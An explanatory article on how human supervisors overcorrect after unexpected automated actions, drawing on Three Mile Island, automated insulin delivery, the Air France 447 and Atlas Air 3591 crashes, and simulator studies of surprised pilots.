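# When human supervisors overcorrect after an unexpected automated action

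## What overcorrection is and how to tell that it happened

Automated systems fly aircraft, steer cars, dose drugs and trade shares. More recently, they also do computer work as AI agents, which are AI models that complete multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser or a command line. Usually a person supervises the system and is responsible for stepping in when it does something unexpected, but stepping in sometimes makes matters worse.

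The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 is a well-documented example. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained out of the reactor system. The plant's emergency injection pumps came on automatically and began to replace it. A light on the control panel had made the operators think the valve was shut. They were used to keeping the water in one tank, the pressurizer, at a specified level, and they feared that the whole system was filling up. So they cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the core was uncovered for long periods and severely damaged. In its October 1979 report, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the flow alone, even with the valve stuck open.

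A supervisor overcorrects when they respond to an automated action too strongly, in the wrong direction or unnecessarily, and the outcome is worse than it would have been with a smaller response or none. The supervisor is the person who is responsible for watching the system and can stop or override it, such as a pilot, driver, clinician, engineer or user of an AI agent. An intervention is anything the supervisor does to stop, override or change what the system is doing. An intervention is called a takeover if the supervisor also takes control of the task.

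The definition covers three forms. A response can be in the right direction but too large, as when a driver feels the car drift left, wrenches the wheel and leaves the road on the right. It can be in the wrong direction, as when a pilot believes the aircraft is banking left when it is banking right, and rolls it further over. Or the supervisor can interrupt a correct action, as the operators at Three Mile Island did when they relied on their instrument readings and habits. None of these forms implies blame, because people can overcorrect while acting sensibly on the information they have.

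### Startle, surprise and automation surprise

Startle is a fast, involuntary bodily reaction to a sudden, intense stimulus such as a bang or a flash. *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reflex typically begins within 100 milliseconds and makes a person blink, raise their shoulders, bend their elbows and flex their fingers. If the threat persists, a general stress response follows, in which breathing and heart rate speed up.

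Surprise is the mismatch between what a person expected and what happened, and it lasts until the person has a new explanation. SKYbrary's *Startle Reflex*, an entry in an online aviation safety library, points out that people can also be surprised when an expected event fails to happen. Startle and surprise can each occur without the other. Lightning in a thunderstorm startles a pilot who knew it might come, while an odd reading on a quiet display surprises without startling.

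Landman (2019), in *Managing Startle and Surprise in the Cockpit*, models how the two reactions affect performance. The model is based on frames, which are structures of knowledge, built from experience, about how a situation unfolds and which behaviour suits it. A pilot with a fitting frame knows which readings matter and can act almost automatically. Surprise arises when an observation conflicts with the frame. The pilot may then decide that the observation was a mistake, add detail to the frame, or replace it. Replacing a frame takes effort, and people tend to put it off. Until a new frame is in place, the readings make no sense to the pilot, who reacts to one thing after another instead of planning ahead.

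Stress makes this work harder. It shifts attention from the person's goals to whatever looks threatening and leaves less working memory for the problem. Landman adds that people in emergencies strongly prefer familiar, simple solutions to ones that need more analysis. A stressed supervisor is therefore likely to take the action that usually helps, whether or not it helps now. The effect can outlast the shock. Landman cites experiments by Thackray in the 1960s and 1970s in which a startling stimulus disrupted pilots' tracking, the continuous matching of a control to a moving target, for at least 30 seconds.

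The sources differ on whether startle or surprise does more harm. SKYbrary describes startle as bypassing conscious decision making and leading to irrational action, though it also calls the reflex extremely rare. Landman attributes the confusion more to the wrong frame than to acute stress, partly because people whom experimenters had misled about an aircraft's bank angle rolled the wrong way too quickly for panic to be the cause. In a simulator study of 26 pilots, Chen and colleagues found that more startle went with slower information processing, but found no significant link for surprise. They measured speed on a side task, sorting spoken numbers into odd and even, so their result concerns the pilots' spare mental capacity and doesn't show whether they understood what was happening to the aircraft.

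Supervisors experience automation surprise when an automated system does something they did not expect or cannot explain. Landman (2017) linked such surprises to the growing complexity of automation, including the many flight modes of a modern autopilot, which can make it harder for the pilot to follow what the aircraft is doing. The supervisor then has to explain both the state of the world and the machine's behaviour at once. Someone who cannot explain the machine's action cannot tell whether it is a fault or a correct reaction to something they missed. Stopping the machine looks cautious in either case, but it may cause harm if the action was correct.

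### What a watcher does not know

In Landman's model, a person perceives, assesses, acts and then perceives the result, so each action is also a small test of the frame. A pilot flying by hand, for example, learns from every movement of the controls how the aircraft is responding. Someone who only watches makes no such tests, and their frame may have stopped fitting some time ago without their noticing, because people easily miss faint signals of events that their frame makes unlikely.

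When the machine does something unexpected or hands over control, the supervisor has little time to regain an understanding of the situation. Landman notes that making sense of a surprise is especially hard for pilots who are not mentally prepared, for example after a long period of automated flight. Startle also usually follows a sudden change when workload is low, according to SKYbrary. People supervising a reliable machine have a low workload most of the time.

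The watcher may also not know what the machine has already done about the problem, whereas a person at the controls knows which corrections they have made. A watcher who takes over may therefore start a new correction when the machine's is only half finished and its effects are still to come.

### Why late, strong corrections overshoot

A correction can overshoot without panic or a wrong frame. It is enough that the person acts strongly on old information. Let e(t) be the error at step t, for instance the distance of a car from the centre of its lane. At each step the driver takes off a fraction k of the error, but of the error as it stood one step earlier:

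e(t+1) = e(t) − k·e(t−1)

Engineers call k the gain. Suppose that the error is 10 at the first two steps, before any correction takes hold.

| Step | k = 0.25 | k = 0.6 | k = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 4.0 | −1.0 |
| 3 | 5.0 | −2.0 | −12.0 |
| 4 | 3.1 | −4.4 | −10.9 |
| 5 | 1.9 | −3.2 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 1.1 | −0.6 | 14.3 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 11.8 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.7 | −4.0 |
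| 9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | −16.9 |

With k = 0.25, the error decays smoothly and never changes sign. With k = 0.6, the first correction removes 6 and leaves 4. The next correction is still based on the old error of 10, so it removes another 6 and the car ends up 2 on the other side. The swings then shrink, from 10 to 4.4 to 1.7. With k = 1.1, the swings grow from 10 to 12 to 14.3 to 16.9, so the driver would have done better not to steer at all, which would have kept the error at 10.

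The delay causes the problem. If the driver could act on the present error, the rule would be e(t+1) = (1 − k)·e(t), and k = 1.1 would take the error from 10 to −1 to 0.1, which is close to perfect.

The limits between the three patterns follow from trying a solution of the form e(t) = r^t. Putting it into the rule gives r² − r + k = 0, so

r = (1 ± √(1 − 4k)) / 2

Up to k = 1/4 the square root is real and both values of r lie between 0 and 1, so the error fades without swinging. Above 1/4 the expression under the root is negative, so r is complex and the error swings. The two values of r multiply to k and have the same size, so each has size √k. The swings change by this factor at each step, which is about 0.77 for k = 0.6 and about 1.05 for k = 1.1. They shrink when k is below 1 and grow when it is above. At exactly 1 the error repeats the cycle 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0 forever. Older information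 lowers both limits. If the driver acts on an error two steps old, they drop from 1/4 and 1 to about 0.15 and 0.62, and at a gain of 0.6 the swings barely shrink.

People correct less mechanically than the equation implies. An experienced driver eases off before the car reaches the centre of the lane, in effect predicting the current error from the earlier one. This requires a feel for the lag, which someone who took control a second ago has had little chance to develop. Surprise delays the response and alarm can make it stronger, and in the equation both changes make growing swings more likely.

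### Two controllers, one error

Overshoot can also happen without any delay if two controllers correct the same error without accounting for each other. If their corrections are equal, they overshoot whenever each removes more than half of the error. Say the error is 10 and the machine and the supervisor each remove 80 percent of it. Either one alone would leave 2, but together they remove 16 and leave −6, an overshoot of 60 percent. If the supervisor first checked what the machine had done, they would remove 80 percent of the remaining 2 and leave 0.4.

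Automated insulin pumps provide an everyday example of overcorrection. People with type 1 diabetes take insulin to keep their blood glucose down. If it falls below 3.9 mmol/l (70 mg/dl), they have hypoglycaemia, or a "low", which they usually treat by eating sugar. In an automated insulin delivery system, or hybrid closed loop, an algorithm uses glucose sensor readings to adjust the pump's insulin every few minutes, while the user still enters doses for meals. When the algorithm predicts a low, it reduces or stops the insulin, often well before the user notices anything. A user who then eats the usual amount of sugar is treating a low that the pump has already begun to treat.

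Clinical guidance therefore advises people on automated insulin delivery to treat lows with less sugar. ADA/EASD's *Management of Type 1 Diabetes Consensus Report* (2025), a consultation draft from the American and European diabetes associations, gives the standard dose as about 15 g of glucose, repeated every 15 minutes until the low resolves. For people on automated delivery, it suggests that 5–10 g may be enough, because the system should already have cut the insulin and too much sugar may trigger more. Bradford Hospitals' *Managing Hypos on CamAPS FX* (2022), a factsheet for users of one such system, advises that half the previous treatment is often enough. Patient instructions from ABCD, a British association of diabetes specialists, also recommend 5–10 g and add "Try to trust the system!!" For children, an Italian paper, *Recommendations for recognizing, risk stratifying, treating,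 and managing children and adolescents*, lowers the dose from 0.3 to 0.1 g per kilogram, or from 9 g to 3 g for a child of 30 kg.

The same mistake occurs with high glucose. *Training and Support for Hybrid Closed-Loop Therapy* (Boughton, Hartnell and colleagues, 2020) explains that the algorithm responds to high glucose by delivering more insulin, but the body absorbs insulin slowly from under the skin, so the reading stays high for a while. A user who loses patience and adds a manual dose is likely to cause low glucose, and the paper includes a 24-hour record in which this happened. Late mealtime doses carry a similar risk because the algorithm has already responded to the food, and some dose calculators count only earlier manual doses, not what the algorithm delivered. The paper advises checking what the system has delivered before adding any insulin.

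Delay also affects the treatment of lows. The sensor sits in the fluid under the skin, where glucose can lag 5–15 minutes behind blood glucose, so the display may still show a low after blood glucose has recovered. For people who tend to over-treat, ADA/EASD recommend a blood test to decide when the low is over. *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy*, an Italian position statement, notes that several systems also lack information because they don't let users enter the sugar they eat to treat a low, which raises the risk of overcorrection.

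Eating nothing would also be wrong. The British hospital guidelines *Using technology to support diabetes care in hospital* warn that suspending insulin works too slowly to treat a low by itself. It is better to eat a smaller amount, which depends on the circumstances. ADA/EASD allow for a further 20 g of carbohydrate after the symptoms pass if much insulin is still active or if exercise caused the low.

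The mechanism is more certain than the amount of harm the usual dose does to pump users. In *How do hypoglycaemias affect the everyday life of people with diabetes*, 43 percent of participants with type 1 diabetes took more than 25 g for a low, but that figure is not specific to automated pumps. *Evaluating Insulin Delivery Systems Using Dynamic Glucose Region Plots* cites observations of more frequent rebound highs among people on automated delivery, and suggests sugar eaten while the insulin is suspended as a plausible explanation for a related pattern in its own data.

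### The counterfactual test

To call a response an overcorrection is to make a claim about what would have happened if the human had responded differently or not at all. Nobody saw this alternative, which is called the counterfactual. Four questions help keep it in mind in every case that follows.

1. What did the machine do?
2. What did the human do?
3. What would have happened with a smaller response, or with none?
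4. Does the answer to question 3 come from a trial, a simulation, an investigation or only a plausible story?

The fourth question matters because the kinds of evidence have different weaknesses. A trial randomly assigns people to different conditions and compares the results, which gives a good estimate of the average effect but does not establish what happened in a particular incident. A simulation can replay that incident with a different human response, but it is only as good as its model of the machine and its surroundings. Investigators reconstruct a single event from recordings and physical traces. Their conclusions about the physics can be well supported even when they have to guess what a crew would have noticed or tried. A plausible story fits the known facts, but nobody has checked it against an alternative.

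The evidence on Three Mile Island comes from an investigation, and the central question was whether the pumps could have replaced the escaping water. About 32,000 gallons escaped in the first 100 minutes, or 320 gallons a minute, and the pumps had been supplying 1,000 gallons a minute before the operators cut them back. Those figures make the commission's conclusion easy to believe. Cutting the flow was an overcorrection because leaving the pumps alone would have been better. The operators also underreacted, because the valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes and they could have stopped the leak by closing a backup valve. Judging that error requires a separate comparison with what would have happened if they had closed it.

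Collections of cases also tend to overrepresent harmful interventions, which usually leave a record such as wreckage, an inquiry or a lawsuit. A supervisor who stops a bad action in time often leaves no record, and may never learn that the action was bad. Suppose supervisors intervene 1,000 times, helping in 990 cases and doing harm in 10. If someone writes up every harmful intervention but only one in a hundred of the helpful ones, the collection will hold about 10 of each, and a reader would put the rate of harm at 50 percent when it is 1 percent. Accident reports can show how overcorrection happens, but measuring how often it happens requires a trial or a complete log that also counts the uneventful interventions.

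## Two airliner crashes: Air France 447 and Atlas Air 3591

Airline accidents are among the best documented cases of overcorrection, because flight recorders store both the aircraft's behaviour and the pilots' control movements. These two crashes began with opposite automated actions. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot disconnected and left the crew to fly manually. On Atlas Air flight 3591 in 2019, the automation started a climb the pilots had not intended. In both cases, the pilot at the controls made a large pitch input (one that raises or lowers the nose), and everyone on board died.

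### Air France 447

Air France 447, an Airbus A330 with 228 people on board, left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, reconstructs the flight's last minutes from recorders raised from the Atlantic seabed almost two years after the crash. Shortly after 2:00 UTC, the captain left the cockpit to rest. The copilot in the right seat, who had 2,936 flying hours, was flying, and a colleague with 6,547 hours was monitoring. The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet with its nose about 2.5° above the horizon.

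An airliner's speed is calculated from the pressure of the oncoming air, which enters forward-facing tubes called Pitot probes. The A330 has three. At high altitude, ice crystals can enter the probes faster than the heaters melt them, and the measured speed then drops although the real speed has not changed. The blockage usually clears within a minute or two. Until it does, the three measured speeds may all disagree, and the autopilot then disconnects.

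The loss of speed data also changed how the controls worked. Normally the A330's computers prevent a pilot from stalling the aircraft. A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when its angle to the oncoming air (the angle of attack) is too steep. When the airspeed readings disagree, the computers switch to a backup mode called "alternate law", in which the pilot gets a stall warning but can still stall the aircraft.

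| Time (UTC) | Aircraft and systems | Pilots |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | Autopilot disconnects and automatic thrust soon follows. Stall protection ends. A gust rolls the aircraft to the right. The left speed display falls from about 275 to 60 knots. | The right-seat copilot takes the controls and moves the stick left and nose-up. |
| 2:10:10–13 | The stall warning sounds twice, for under a second each time. | |
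| from 2:10:16 | Pitch rises to as much as 11° in ten seconds. | The monitoring pilot calls out the loss of the speeds. The flying pilot rolls almost from stop to stop and pulls the nose up. |
| by 2:10:36 | The aircraft passes about 37,000 feet. The left speed display recovers after 29 seconds and reads 223 knots. | The monitoring pilot has asked several times for a descent. The flying pilot lowers the nose somewhat. |
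| 2:10:49 | Pitch is just above 6° and the roll is under control. | |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously at about 37,500 feet. | The flying pilot selects full thrust and pulls the nose up again. |
| about 2:11:06 | All three speed displays agree, at 185 knots. The aircraft then peaks at about 38,000 feet, with pitch and angle of attack both at 16°. | Nose-up inputs continue. |
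| 2:11:37 | | The monitoring pilot takes control. The other takes it back almost at once without saying so. |
| 2:11:42–45 | The stall warning stops after 54 seconds. The aircraft is at about 35,000 feet and falling at 10,000 feet a minute. The angle of attack exceeds 40°. | The captain returns. The flying pilot holds the stick nose-up for about 30 seconds. |
| about 2:12:17 | The speeds become valid and the stall warning returns. | The flying pilot pushes the nose down. |
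| 2:14:28 | The recording ends with the nose 16° up and the aircraft falling at 10,912 feet a minute. | |

The early climb was harmful because it used up speed. If thrust only balances drag, an aircraft that climbs a height h slows from v₀ to v₁ according to v₁² = v₀² − 2gh. At 35,000 feet and Mach 0.8, the true airspeed is about 461 knots, or 237 metres a second. Climbing 2,000 feet (610 metres) reduces it to √(237² − 2 × 9.81 × 610), or about 210 metres a second, a loss of 11 percent. The thinner air lowers the indicated speed by roughly another 4 percent. Together, the two effects account for about 40 of the 50 knots the aircraft had lost by 2:10:36. In cruise, the stall warning speed is only about 40 knots below the normal cruising speed, so little margin was left.

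### What the crew saw and heard

The ice also interfered with the stall warning. The angle at which the warning sounds depends on the measured Mach number, and falsely low readings raised that angle to about 10°. According to BEA, the second of the two brief warnings should have lasted about two seconds longer, and a third should have followed. The crew would have found this fuller warning harder to ignore.

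The warning was misleading in a different way once the aircraft had stalled. If all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and the warning stops. This was designed to avoid false alarms when there is too little airflow for a good measurement. But Air France 447 was falling so steeply that its measured speeds dropped below this limit, and the warning stopped while the stall was at its worst. When the flying pilot finally pushed the nose down, the readings became valid and the warning started again. Pushing the nose down was the right action, but to a pilot who did not know this logic, it would have appeared to cause the stall. Nobody can establish whether this pilot drew that conclusion.

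The flight director posed a similar risk. Its two crossbars on the main display show a pilot how to steer to follow the path the autopilot would fly. The crew never switched it off, so the bars vanished when the airspeed readings disagreed and came back when two of them matched. Investigators later calculated that from 2:10:26 to 2:10:36 the bars guided the pilot towards a climb of 6,000 feet a minute. From 2:10:47 to 2:11:40, when the stall warning was sounding almost throughout, they guided him towards a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. In both periods, a pilot who followed the bars would have kept the nose up.

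Other cues could also have suggested raising the nose. When a probe ices up on this type of aircraft, the displayed altitude can drop by 300 to 350 feet, which may look like a descent that needs correcting. An arrow that predicts speed ten seconds ahead showed the aircraft accelerating around the time the continuous stall warning began. BEA notes that pilots regard flying too fast as a serious danger, partly because of their theoretical training, although modern airliners handle it better than older ones. A pilot who feared overspeed could sensibly raise the nose to slow down.

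### What a smaller response would have done

Airbus had a procedure for unreliable airspeed. If the bad readings put the flight at risk, the crew was to switch off the autopilot, flight director and automatic thrust, then set a fixed pitch (5° in cruise) and thrust, all from memory. A given combination of pitch and thrust produces a roughly predictable speed, so the pilot can fly safely without a speed reading. Once the aircraft was stable, the crew was to look up more exact values for level flight in a table and find out which sensors were wrong.

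Air France had split the procedure into a memory part and a table, and the Air France 447 crew used neither. Crews who judged that the flight was not at risk could go straight to the table, but they then got no reminder to switch off the automatic systems.

BEA used a computer simulation to test what would have happened if the pilot had not responded. The investigators modelled the aircraft, added wind and gusts until its motion matched the recordings, and then removed the pilot's inputs. The simulated aircraft rolled gradually to the left, but its pitch and altitude changed little. The simulation covers only the period up to 2:10:54, because the model was valid only within the range of conditions known from test flights. The result strongly supports the finding that the pilot's own inputs caused the climb. The crew would still have needed to stop the roll while waiting for the ice to melt.

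On other flights that lost reliable speed readings, holding roughly the normal attitude was often enough. The investigators studied 13 such cases, all involving Airbus A330s or A340s in cruise. The autopilot disconnected every time, and the longest continuous loss of a valid speed lasted 3 minutes 20 seconds. The investigators found no sign that any crew had carried out the procedure for unreliable speed readings, and four crews had not even recognised the problem. Yet all 13 aircraft stayed within their safe flight limits. The crews mostly held a cruise attitude or descended slightly, and apart from five deliberate descents after stall warnings, altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet. These were the cases with enough data to study, so they cannot be used to calculate an accident rate.

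A fourteenth flight, operated by the Brazilian airline TAM in 2003, is the closest comparison to Air France 447. After at least two probes iced over, both pilots pulled the nose up, one of them as far as the stick would go. Pitch reached 13° and the angle of attack 10°. When the stall warning sounded, they pushed the nose down hard. Forces ranged from 1.96 g to −0.26 g, but altitude varied by less than 600 feet and the plane did not crash, so an excessive first response was not enough to cause a crash. The Air France 447 pilot had also lowered the pitch to about 6° before the continuous stall warning began, but then pulled the nose up again.

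### Atlas Air 3591

On 23 February 2019, Atlas Air 3591, a Boeing 767, was carrying cargo for Amazon from Miami to Houston. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) covers the accident in *Rapid Descent and Crash into Water* (2020). The first officer was flying, the captain was monitoring, and a third pilot was travelling in the cockpit as a passenger. About 40 miles from the airport, the plane was descending to 3,000 feet on autopilot with its speedbrakes (wing panels that add drag and reduce lift) extended.

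As Atlas Air 3591 entered the edge of a cold front, its go-around mode came on. Pilots use this mode to abandon a landing, and it adds thrust and raises the nose for a climb. The switches that activate it are on the underside of the thrust levers, close to the speedbrake lever. Atlas told its pilots to keep a hand on the speedbrake lever while the speedbrakes were extended. In a simulator, investigators found that this could put a first officer's left wrist almost against a go-around switch. They concluded that light turbulence had probably knocked the first officer's wrist or watch into it.

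| Time (local) | Aircraft and systems | Pilots |
|---|---|---|
| 12:38:31 | Go-around mode comes on at about 6,300 feet. Pitch is 1° nose-down. | The captain is setting up the approach and talking to air traffic control. |
| 12:38:31–37 | Thrust increases and pitch rises to about 4° nose-up. | The first officer probably retracts the speedbrakes. |
| from about 12:38:37 | The nose starts to drop. The autopilot stays engaged. | The first officer, in all likelihood, pushes the control column forward hard enough to override the autopilot. |
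| 12:38:44–45 | The descent steepens. | The first officer says "oh" and then "whoa". |
| 12:38:46 | The two halves of the elevator, the tail surface that controls pitch, move apart. | The captain pulls back while the first officer keeps pushing. |
| 12:38:48–51 | Airspeed is above 250 knots and the wing is nowhere near a stall. | The first officer says twice that the aircraft is stalling. |
| 12:38:56 | The aircraft is at about 3,000 feet, having pitched down to about 49°. | The captain asks what is going on. Both pilots then probably pull. |
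| 12:39:03 | The recording ends at more than 400 knots, with the nose still 20° down. | |

The impact came 32 seconds after the mode change. Neither pilot mentioned the new mode or disconnected the autopilot, although "GA" had appeared in green at the top of both main displays.

### Why acceleration feels like pitching up

The NTSB concluded that the first officer had probably experienced a somatogravic illusion, in which a person mistakes acceleration for a change of pitch. The otoliths, small organs in the inner ear, respond to gravity and acceleration in the same way. Forward acceleration presses a pilot into the seat back, just as tilting the seat backwards would. A pilot can normally tell the difference by looking at the horizon, but in cloud has to trust the instruments over the sensation.

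The size of the illusion follows from the direction of the total force. If a is the part of the felt force that pushes the pilot into the seat back and n is the part that pushes the pilot down into the seat, both measured in g, the apparent nose-up angle is

φ = arctan(a / n)

The flight recorder measured a peak forward acceleration of 0.27 g. Under a normal load of n = 1, this feels like a nose-up pitch of about 15°. Pushing the nose down reduces n, making everyone lighter in their seats, and the apparent angle grows to about 28° at n = 0.5 and 90° at n = 0, as though the aircraft were standing on its tail. If n falls below zero, the pilot seems to tumble backwards. These values of n are illustrative, but the investigators' calculation from the flight data showed the same pattern, with the felt force swinging sharply towards the tail once the nose had dropped.

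Pushing the nose down makes it feel higher, so a pilot who trusts this sensation feels a need to push harder. A driver who oversteers can see the car reach the other side of the lane and knows that the correction went too far. In cloud, the first officer could have learned that he had overcorrected only from the instruments, and the comments about a stall suggest that he was not reading them effectively.

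The illusion remains an inference because no instrument records what a pilot feels. The investigators describe it as likely, based on the close match in time between the acceleration and the forward pushes, together with the probable cloud and the words on the voice recorder.

### What would have happened without the push

Atlas Air 3591 would almost certainly have climbed if nobody had touched the controls. In go-around mode, the automation was designed to hold the existing speed and track and climb at 2,000 feet a minute or more. When investigators pressed the go-around switch in a 767 simulator at 6,400 feet with the speedbrakes out, the aircraft climbed. Unlike the French investigators of Air France 447, they did not replay the accident without the first officer's inputs, but predicting a short, automatic climb requires much less modelling.

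The climb would have carried some risk, because the air traffic controller had told the crew to descend quickly to pass beneath departing traffic. The best response was therefore to disconnect the automation and return to the planned descent, as described in Atlas's training material. The crew had time to notice the mode, since the aircraft was more than a mile above the ground and climbing.

A US database of voluntary safety reports contained 11 accidental go-around activations between 1990 and 2017, all on aircraft types other than the 767. Every crew corrected the problem, although some strayed from their assigned altitude and one Boeing 747 came close enough to a stall to set off its warning. The NTSB therefore says accidental activation on the 767 may be "rare and typically benign". However, voluntary reports come from crews who survived, and some crews may not have reported an event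 they fixed at once.

The investigators also knew of a 1994 crash at Nagoya, Japan, in which the first officer of an Airbus A300 activated go-around mode by mistake during the approach. The crew tried to continue the landing by hand while the autopilot was still engaged. By the time they disconnected it, the aircraft was so far out of trim that it pitched up steeply and stalled, and 264 of the 271 people on board died. The crew's aim of continuing the descent was reasonable, but they should have disconnected the autopilot first.

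### Other explanations

Both reports name several causes, including some outside the cockpit. In the Atlas case, the first officer's record is the strongest alternative to explaining the crash by a general human tendency to overcorrect. He had left two airlines without completing initial training, failed tests at a third and failed to qualify as captain at a fourth. At Atlas he failed his first practical test on the 767 and passed four days later, after extra training. An instructor at a previous employer recalled that when surprised he became extremely anxious and pressed buttons without thinking. The NTSB found that this weakness made his response worse, but accepted that illusions, stress and startle can affect any pilot.

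Atlas did not know the first officer's whole history. He had left two employers off his application, and the airline's staff missed a note in the records about the failed promotion. A national database that might have revealed the rest was years overdue. Still, his record looks more predictive in hindsight than it was. He later passed his recurrent checks at Atlas, including one in July 2018 that covered recovery from unusual attitudes.

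The captain's monitoring also failed. He was busy with the flight computer and the radio, and took hold of the controls about 15 seconds after the mode change. Atlas's rules required him to announce that he had control, but he did not, and for about ten seconds the two pilots pulled and pushed against each other. The first officer, who was supervising the automation, intervened far too strongly, while the captain, who was supervising the first officer, intervened too late and without taking full command. Advice to "intervene less" would therefore have suited only the first officer.

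The Air France 447 crew's records, by contrast, show less that set them apart from other pilots. All three pilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed during the latest training season. Their listed stall exercises were older, and both copilots had done theirs during their original training on the smaller Airbus A320. On the A320, the stall warning threshold is often set for low altitudes and does not vary with Mach number. Monitoring was weak on this flight too. The monitoring pilot noticed the climb and asked for a descent, but BEA judges that he identified the deviation late and that the flying pilot corrected it too little.

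The investigators asked whether another crew would have behaved in the same way. The 13 comparison flights suggest that crews normally failed to use the procedure. That failure therefore does little to explain why this particular flight crashed, but it was a serious flaw in a safety system that depended on the procedure. Airbus had classed the loss of speed readings as "major", below the two most serious grades, because it assumed that crews were trained in the procedure. By December 2008 it had told the European regulator of 17 cases of temporary probe blockage since 2003, nine of them in 2008. On 30 March 2009, nine weeks before the crash, the regulator wrote that it saw no need to require replacement of the probes.

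These explanations mostly concern why the pilots responded as they did and why nobody stopped them, so they are consistent with the finding that the responses caused the crashes. On Atlas Air 3591, overcorrection describes the physical cause almost completely, because the aircraft was climbing safely until the first officer pushed it into a dive. The first officer's weaknesses and the illusion explain why he pushed, and the captain's delay explains why the push continued.

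Overcorrection explains less of the Air France crash. It fits the first 46 seconds, when the flying pilot pulled too hard and a stable aircraft climbed into thin air and lost speed. The aircraft then approached a stall, which called for a firm push, and the pilot pulled. This was again a response in the wrong direction, but by then leaving the controls alone would no longer have been enough. BEA lists the failure to recognise the stall as a separate cause, and the misleading warning and displays matter most in this phase.

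The two automated actions also left the pilots with different duties. When the autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic, a pilot had to take over, and the copilot was right to do so, but he overcorrected. Over Texas the automation was still flying, and the first officer could have spent several seconds reading the displays before doing anything. A rule of waiting before acting would therefore have helped more on the Atlas flight. The Air France crew needed a modest default action they could take before they understood the fault, and the 5° pitch target was meant to provide one.

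### What the authorities recommended

BEA issued 41 recommendations to French, European, US, Brazilian, Senegalese and international authorities. Many dealt with the long search for the wreckage, including flight recorders, the transmission of flight data and the coordination of rescue services. The recommendations most relevant to the crew's response covered initial and recurrent pilot training, more realistic simulators and exercises, arrangements for relieving a captain, and cockpit ergonomics. The investigators examined the ergonomics of the flight director, the stall warning and the display of fault messages. Other recommendations concerned aircraft certification and how airlines and manufacturers learn from incidents.

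After the Atlas crash, the NTSB made six new recommendations to the US Federal Aviation Administration. Four were about choosing pilots. The board asked the agency to have experienced flight staff review applicants' records early, to complete the national records database, to make it searchable by pilot certificate number, and to set up a confidential pool of data on which selection methods work. It also repeated earlier requests for better training records and for cockpit cameras, which would have shown what the crew did and what information they had.

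A fifth recommendation was to alert 767 and 757 pilots to how close the speedbrake lever is to the go-around switch. The sixth was to study whether airliners could use a system, already fitted to some US military fighters, that automatically steers an aircraft away from the ground when a collision is imminent. None of the six called for moving the switch or making the announcement of the mode more prominent.

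## Experiments that surprise pilots in a simulator

Researchers can give a pilot the same emergency twice in a simulator, once announced and once not. This comes close to rerunning a flight with the same crew and a warning of what is coming, which accident investigators cannot do.

### The same stall, expected and unexpected

Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, tested 20 airline pilots who had flown about 7,000 hours on average. The pilots first practised eight recoveries from stalls and unusual attitudes in a moving simulator. Each pilot then flew into the same stall twice, once with warning and once without, in an order that varied between pilots. A sudden tailwind took 75 knots off the airspeed in five seconds, while the simulator trimmed the nose up without the pilot noticing.

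For the announced stall, the experimenters told the pilots that the aircraft would stall as it crossed a landmark. For the unannounced stall, they led the pilots to believe that a new part of the experiment, on illusions of movement, had begun, and that they would start a climb at the landmark and pay attention to how it felt. Just before the aircraft reached the landmark, the experimenters asked the pilots to rate their motion sickness on a scale beside the thrust levers, which drew their eyes away from the displays as the stall began.

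The researchers scored four steps based on the US regulator's standard stall recovery.

| Recovery step | Stall expected | Stall unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off automatic thrust at least two seconds before any significant control input | 11 of 20 (55%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Begin by pushing the nose down, without strong roll or rudder inputs at the same time | 16 of 20 (80%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
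| Push soon enough and for long enough to end the stall warning, and don't set it off again | 10 of 20 (50%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Use nose-down trim to help | 9 of 20 (45%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |

Altogether, the pilots met 46 of 80 criteria when they expected the stall and 20 of 80 when they did not. No pilot met more criteria when surprised. Differences in skill between pilots cannot explain the gap, because the researchers compared each pilot with himself. Fear is also an unlikely explanation, because the pilots' anxiety did not rise significantly, while their ratings of surprise rose from 1.4 to 8.4 on a scale of 0 to 10.

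The sickness question weakens the design because the pilots were distracted as well as surprised. Looking away probably explains some of the delay in their first response, which came after 4.1 seconds instead of 2.0. It is a less convincing explanation for skipping the trim later in the recovery.

All the pilots recovered safely, and they lost on average only 186 feet more altitude when the stall surprised them. Many also missed steps when they knew the stall was coming, so the short practice had not made them proficient. Landman and colleagues accept that surprise might not affect fully proficient pilots.

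PsyPost's *Eye tracking study shows how unexpected aviation events can disrupt a pilot's cockpit scan* describes Kinney's simulator study, in which no pilots crashed after an engine failure they expected, but only 54.5 percent landed safely after an unexpected one. During the unexpected failure, the pilots looked outside more and at their instruments less. Those who landed safely had spent more time looking at airspeed, attitude and altitude than those who crashed.

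### Delayed, omitted and excessive responses

A surprised pilot can respond too late, leave out a step or do too much. Only the last is overcorrection in the narrow sense, and these experiments provide less evidence for it than for delays and omissions.

In the stall experiment, one surprised pilot recovered speed and then pulled up too hard and too early, which set off the stall warning again. That pilot clearly overcorrected, but the averages are less conclusive. Repeat warnings lasted 1.7 seconds in the unexpected stall and 1.0 in the expected one, and the peak load on the aircraft was 1.57 g compared with 1.50 g. Both differences narrowly missed statistical significance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that surprise disrupts a trained response but only weak evidence that it makes the response too strong.

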